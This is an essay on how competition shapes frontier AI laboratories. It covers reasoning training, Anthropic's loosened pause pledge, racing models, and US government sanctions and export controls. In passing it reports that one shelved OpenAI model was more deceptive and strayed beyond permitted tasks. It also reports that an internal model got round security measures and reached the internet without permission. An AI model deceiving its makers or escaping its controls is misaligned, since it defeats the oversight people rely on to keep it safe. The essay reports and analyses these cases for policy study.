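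Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put more weight on safety. In 2022 they held back a working version of their chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic has the right to elect a majority of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that this will restrain commercial pressure, because the company and its larger shareholders are the main parties who can sue the trustees. Those parties have strong reason to sue a trustee who harms the business, but little reason to sue one who allows something profitable and unsafe. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest ever initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*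 (2026).

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. The company then built one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis and released a series of chatbots called Grok. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026.

DeepSeek has kept more of its original character. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran the hedge fund that funded it, so in its early years it did not have to please outside investors. Like the others, it sells access to its models, but it does so at low prices and lets anyone download them.

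The laboratories' aims were less different than their slogans, so their histories show less convergence than they seem to. All five set out to build very capable general AI, though they disagreed about who should benefit, how careful to be and whether to seek profit. Once large language models seemed the quickest route to general AI, people who wanted to build it had a reason to train them whatever their rivals did. This shared aim therefore explains much of the technical similarity between the laboratories. It explains less of the commercial similarity, since two of the five had been wary of products.

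### How training in reasoning spread

Laboratories used to improve a chatbot mainly by training it on more text and then on examples of good answers. Training a model to reason at length adds a stage in which the model gets problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or coding tasks. It makes many attempts at each problem, showing its working, and the training process makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to write longer working, try alternatives and correct its mistakes. Users can also get better answers by letting it work for longer.

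OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The other four laboratories followed within six months.

| Laboratory | First public reasoning model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
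| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The French company Mistral followed with a reasoning model in June 2025. That August, OpenAI built reasoning into GPT-5, which became the default model in ChatGPT, so hundreds of millions of people had access to the method less than a year after it was first released.

None of the five laboratories failed during those months, so nearly all of this was adaptation. The Price equation shows how little selection could have contributed. Suppose OpenAI had 60 per cent of the group's sales when it was the only user of the method, and 65 per cent by the time everyone had adopted it. The share of sales from laboratories using the method would have risen from 60 to 100 per cent. Only 5 of those 40 points would come from OpenAI's growth, and the other 35 from its rivals adopting the method.

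It is harder to say how much the rivals copied. OpenAI hid the model's full working and kept the details of its training secret, but it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more computing time per answer. Those charts gave other laboratories reason to pursue the approach. Some were probably developing it already. Researchers at Google had shown in 2022 that language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, and several groups had since published ways to train models on their own successful working. Laboratories that read the same papers may reach the same method at about the same time without copying each other.

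DeepSeek then made copying much easier by releasing the full R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper describing how it had trained the model. In one experiment, this training alone raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. After the paper came out, a competent team with enough computers no longer had to guess at the method.

### Failure, funding, staff and imitation

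Researchers who change employers take methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta's Llama 4 models, released that April without a reasoning version, had been poorly received, so the company had an obvious reason to hire experts. But hiring from OpenAI was not essential. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

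Well-funded laboratories have rarely failed outright, though a few have stopped competing. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion the next year to build a kind and supportive personal assistant. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and what remained of Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. This is a case of selection against a different aim, but only one. Inflection's assistant may have failed because few people wanted it, because Inflection could not afford to keep up with OpenAI, or because Microsoft made a very good offer.

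Investors have probably had a larger effect than failures, because they decide which organisations become frontier laboratories. The need for capital filters laboratories as the reading test filters children for admission to Sober's classroom. If training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, every frontier laboratory will have either rich investors or a rich parent company, even if nobody changed their mind about money. The Allen Institute still exists, but it is not a frontier laboratory.

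In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a different explanation of why organisations in one field grow alike. They argued that three kinds of pressure make organisations more similar without necessarily making them more efficient. According to the abstract of a reprint of *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), the main force behind bureaucracy had moved "from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions".

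Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that control something others need. Examples include OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general and investors' demands for ordinary shares. Mimetic pressure leads people to imitate others when they are unsure what works. Unlike Alchian, who also expected managers to copy, DiMaggio and Powell don't rely on competition to sort good copies from bad. Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional ties. AI researchers attend the same few conferences and often move between the same employers, so they tend to agree on which problems are important before any manager tells them.

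This theory predicts that organisations will become most alike when they depend on the same suppliers, have vague goals and are unsure which methods work. These conditions fit AI laboratories rather well, including the vague goals, such as "benefit humanity".

The theory explains the laboratories' legal forms better than their training methods. Laboratories could measure how much reasoning training improved their models' test scores, so they had a competitive reason to adopt it. Nobody has shown that a public benefit corporation trains better models, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and xAI all chose that form at some point. OpenAI justified its choice by saying that many others used it. xAI gave up the status in 2024 and still raised billions, which suggests that laboratories were following a convention and didn't need the status to survive.

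### Where laboratories still differ

If competition left no slack, laboratories should also have converged on anything that matters to customers, including whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this by asking models difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 50 per cent means that it gave 200 wrong answers and admitted ignorance on the other 200.

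The rates differed very widely in autumn 2026. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put it at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran some models at maximum effort and others at high effort, but that is unlikely to account for a gap between 4 and 59 per cent.

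Most of the tests that laboratories advertise give no marks for a blank answer and deduct none for a wrong one, so a model can raise its score by guessing. This gives every laboratory an incentive to train models that guess. Google's low rates of guessing show that a laboratory can resist the incentive and still have a model at the top of the rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept many customers with models that guess far more.

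However, these models had been on sale for only weeks or months, and the differences may shrink if customers eventually leave the models that guess. Some customers may prefer a model that always attempts an answer, for instance when they want ideas that they will check anyway. In that case the laboratories are serving different customers, as Fiat and Ferrari do, and the gap is weaker evidence of slack.

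Laboratories also differ over releasing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying its maker. DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models. Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private but have released those of some smaller models. xAI has released the weights of some older models, and Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private. According to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), the best model with downloadable weights, made by a Chinese company other than DeepSeek, was about three months behind the best models with private weights.

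A company that gives away its main product may not have much slack, because a follower can gain from doing so. Foreign businesses that would never send their data to a Chinese company may be willing to run its model on their own machines, and free models make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. The differences in guessing are therefore better evidence of slack than the differences over releasing weights. Laboratories also have some room on timing, since OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after disappointing safety tests and stayed in business.

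### Selection by growth

Few laboratories have failed, but selection could still act through growth, which has been very unequal. The analyst who spoke to O'Brien said OpenAI appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. The sums investors provide can change a laboratory's size within a year.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train their models to reason and all sell subscriptions, so a customer who moves from one to another does not make either practice more common. Such moves could still affect how often the average chatbot guesses, because the laboratories' models differ in this. Funding has the most effect earlier on, when it determines who can afford to train a frontier model, and this probably explains why no independent charity is among the leaders.

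Investors' preferences may also be less strict than the history of OpenAI suggests. Anthropic made its record share sale while a trust had the right to elect most of its directors, and OpenAI reached a value of $852 billion while a non-profit formally controlled it. Either investors will accept limits on their power when they expect large enough profits, or they don't believe that anyone will use those limits against them.

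Google could pay for its research from advertising, so its conduct helps show how much the need for outside capital explains. It still reorganised DeepMind around a rival to ChatGPT within months, before chatbots had visibly hurt its search business. Its managers acted because they expected to lose customers if they waited, not because anyone withheld money. They took the threat seriously early, unlike the Qing officials who trusted their old institutions.

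## Anthropic's pause pledge and other safety commitments under competition

A promise to stop work under stated conditions is easier to check than a founding aim such as "benefit humanity", which is too vague to show whether competition has changed a laboratory's conduct. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, loosened it in October 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. The main reason it gave was that other laboratories might not stop work too.

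### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on those biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's best model at the time. Level 3 would cover models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

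Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It would test a model each time the model's effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more computers, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100, and a model that narrowly passed at 99 would face its next test at 396, still below 600.

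Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy.

The 2023 policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own, and said it had added this rule to avoid a "race to the bottom". But its board could amend the policy after consulting the company's trust, so Anthropic could always change the promise before it became burdensome.

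By May 2025 a footnote in the policy contained a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, trace this exception to the policy's second version, of October 2024, well before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

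The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 it activated level 3 safeguards, including programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with advanced access. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

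### How the framework spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in their rules for AI developers.

Competition may have helped the idea spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that many recruits join because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The mechanism is plausible because employees are part of a laboratory's selection environment, as OpenAI's board found out in 2023. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's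 good influence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

A framework is also much easier to copy than a pause, because a company can publish thresholds, appoint an officer and report its test results without delaying anything. DiMaggio and Powell would expect organisations that are unsure what works to copy each other in this way, whether or not it makes anybody safer.

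Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic has to build leading models to set an example, so it encourages rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks the example is worth it. Mowshowitz disagrees because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its level 3 protections, publish a list of safety goals and report regularly on the risks of its models. The new version turned some more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, into recommendations to the industry, and it dropped the general promise to pause.

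Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The version in force in December 2026 is 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary safeguards; if they fail, withdraw the model or pause training | "Strongly consider" pausing |
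| If rivals are careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to adopt the strongest measures alone |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's earlier policy began with a high standard that the company could lower if rivals were careless. The new policy begins with a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise under certain conditions.

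Anthropic promises that if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

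The bar for "highly capable" is very high. A model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The conditions also leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with two rivals and just one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A promise to delay would matter most in a close race like this.

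### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. The risk depends on what all the developers do, so Anthropic thought it made little sense to promise a fixed level of safety for its own models alone.

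Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had expected the danger thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but they turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, though the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

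The threshold for automating AI research was becoming just as hard to judge. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its newest model could not do all the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would coordinate safeguards by the time models became more dangerous. Instead, policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress in the US federal government. Some safeguards might be impossible for any company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

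A laboratory that can't tell whether its model is dangerous, or can't protect it from thieves, has good reason to rewrite its policy. But neither problem explains why Anthropic gave up the pause, because a laboratory with either problem could wait. The reasons not to wait are that rivals would get ahead, the company would earn less, or people would go without the benefits of a better model. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on competition, unless it wanted to keep going for the revenue or the benefits.

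### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They thought a pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. If a company reports that the risk is too high but carries on anyway, the report is much easier to ignore. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the pledge was firmer than it was.

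Critics thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, for example by committing to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also thought the company should have been pushing harder for regulation if collective action was the real problem. In the new reports, Anthropic mostly assessed itself, since outside review was compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund argued that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so serious. Williams and Freund preferred an honest retreat, especially as they had never thought a pause likely. They also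 noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it depends on the untested assumption that Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused. The non-binding goals have had at least some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early.

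### A situation that "has not yet arisen"

Version 3.0 describes a careful developer that pauses and loses out to careless ones. Anthropic wrote there that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and version 3.4 repeats the sentence. So Anthropic did not think that any laboratory had lost its place by pausing. No laboratory with the pledge had shrunk or failed because of it, so selection can't explain why the pledge ended.

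If Anthropic sincerely expected to fall behind, dropping the pledge was anticipatory adaptation. That interpretation fits the company's stated reasons and its conditional promises, which would restore some of the restraint if the pressure eased. But the pressure depended on what the people in charge believed, as it did with the Swedish railways and the Soviet germ weapons.

Anthropic may instead have chosen freely and used competition as a justification. Its leaders believed strongly in the benefits of AI, and they dropped the pledge just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of the thresholds. That timing is suspicious, though a company that feared being overtaken would also have acted then. One reason to doubt this explanation is that a company that only wanted an excuse could have kept the pledge, and the credit for having it, by continuing to declare its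 models below the thresholds or by using the 2024 exception.

Anthropic called its predicament a collective action problem. The term describes the incentives facing all the laboratories rather than the reasoning of Anthropic's leaders, so it is compatible with anticipatory adaptation. However, it also requires that all the laboratories prefer general restraint to a general race.

### Two laboratories decide whether to pause

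Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused.

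Now suppose a government fines any laboratory that continues, at a cost of 2.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the fine, if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Pausing is now better in both cases, so both laboratories pause and neither pays the fine, although they want the same things as before. Any fine above 1 would be enough, because continuing was worth only 1 more than pausing before the fine.

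A change of motives could also make a laboratory pause, but less reliably. If A's leaders disliked continuing as much as they would dislike the fine, A would pause. B, without those scruples, would continue and collect 4 while A got 1. If these gains paid for computers and staff, B would soon be the larger laboratory, and selection would favour laboratories without A's scruples, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared.

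The laboratories might also restrain each other without a government. Suppose they decide every month whether to pause, and each pauses until the other breaks the arrangement, after which both resume development for good. A laboratory that breaks it gains 1 in the first month and loses 1 in every later month, so it benefits only if it expects fewer than one further month of rivalry. Anthropic's conditional promises rely on similar reasoning, but they work only if each laboratory can see what the others are doing. A laboratory that expects the next model to decide the whole contest has no later losses to deter it.

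*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that last possibility as a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI would be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. Teams differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity, e. It is 0 if a team would be equally happy for a rival to build safe AI, and 1 if the team thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

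If no team knows how able anyone is, each of n teams chooses:

s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here μ is how widely ability can vary, compared with the advantage from skipping precautions. With μ fixed at 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a precaution level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose a level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Both more rivals and more hostility between them make the race more dangerous, so motives still matter in a collective action problem.

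If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows precautions of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows full precautions. This resembles Anthropic's promise to be more careful when it is clearly ahead. Yet on average the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because those in a close race cut their precautions. Anthropic's policy requires more information about rivals to work. However, the model leaves out agreements and penalties. It also has only one race and one winner, whereas real laboratories keep selling new AI models and can recover from losing a round.

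### Delays in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", relayed the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

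The missed release did OpenAI no obvious harm, but it is weak evidence that the company sacrificed anything for safety. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so holding it back may have protected sales as well as users.

In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security measures and reached the internet without permission. The same article reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

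Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This limit is modest, since the fastest rival took 69 days to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model.

These delays fit badly with the two-laboratory example, in which nobody pauses alone. Anthropic had less reason to fear pausing alone by then, because OpenAI had already slowed down and leaders of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call for slower development, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. The delay may also have benefited Anthropic. Lotz notes that pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington, and a company that expects regulation may gain by showing restraint first. Or a delay of a month or two may do a company too little harm to matter.

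Whatever the reason, Anthropic had more room to slow down than its argument in February implied, since it delayed training voluntarily after withdrawing a promise to pause. It is too early to know how much the delay will set the company back, so the decision shows only that Anthropic's leaders thought it could withstand one.

Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. So for him, the outcome worth 3 in the example is a slower race rather than no race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slower race is not enough. He expects that making advanced AI very safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and he would pause research now while trying to negotiate an international agreement. Laboratories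 that all say they want restraint may therefore disagree about how much, and each can reject the others' version.

### A shared limit and how to measure it

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026).

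A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

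Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that a laboratory can calculate for any language model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models, which can improve a model's mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

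Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is serious. In the two-laboratory example, the fine works because it applies to any laboratory that continues. If it applied only to those that improved their perplexity, a laboratory could continue in another way and pay nothing. Competition would then change how laboratories made their models more capable, without slowing them down.

A company that breaks a voluntary limit also faces no fine. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, safety tests, and independent evaluators inside the companies. If Congress passed it, a laboratory could slow down knowing that its American rivals had to do the same.

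## Governments as rivals, buyers and regulators of AI

The law Amodei proposed would have Congress restrain every American laboratory at once. But the US government also buys AI for its armed forces and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Each of these roles affects what laboratories gain or lose by their conduct. In 2026 the government punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its models, and a few months later for making them too widely available.

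### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Its terms allowed more than those for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

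That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep potential saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

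Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the sanctions. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's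 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

A large customer can select among companies in this way. If the department moves its spending to laboratories that accept any lawful use, contracts that allow any lawful use become more common in military AI, even if no laboratory changes its policy. The sanctions also gave other suppliers an incentive to avoid a similar dispute, and trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

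Anthropic nevertheless had enough slack to refuse. It made its record share sale in November, after losing an appeal over the sanctions, so investors evidently didn't expect the loss of military customers to ruin it. The sale is a weak test of what the full sanctions would have done, because a judge had blocked most of them since March.

### What the courts decided

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Anthropic had no way to change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. She also pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared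 sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" about a new draft of the contract.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. At a hearing in May, the judges had disagreed about whether a risk requires bad intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that the model was "still unpredictable". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

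The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. So although unpredictability is a reasonable concern about any AI model in a weapons system, it doesn't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the appeal ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems, and Lin's ruling prevents it from imposing the wider boycott.

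### Voluntary reviews and withdrawn models

Loesel (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, writes that within hours of starting his second term, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had made frontier AI laboratories share safety test results with the government. Trump said such rules would slow innovation and give China the lead.

The administration reconsidered after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. Just Security attributes the withdrawal to worries about slowing American companies in their race with China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that Trump had reportedly received calls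 from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

He signed a narrower order on 2 June. As Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains, officials would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence.

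Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action on Fable as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, probably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. It restored them on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon apparently triggered the controls by reporting a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Transformer could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

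On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licence. The think tank often criticises Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI accepted a request it openly disliked two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

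The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose how the reviews worked ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). A laboratory that doesn't know the threshold for review has a reason to ask permission even for models that may not be covered.

The government treated Anthropic as too restrictive in February and as not restrictive enough in June. A state that wanted unrestricted use of the best AI for itself, and less of it for foreigners, would have done both, even though the actions seem contradictory. OpenAI's experience suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the limits on release, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

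### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...").

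Like a fuel tax, the act applies to any company that sells in Europe, so foreign competition does little to undermine it. A laboratory could withdraw a model from Europe, but it would lose a very large market.

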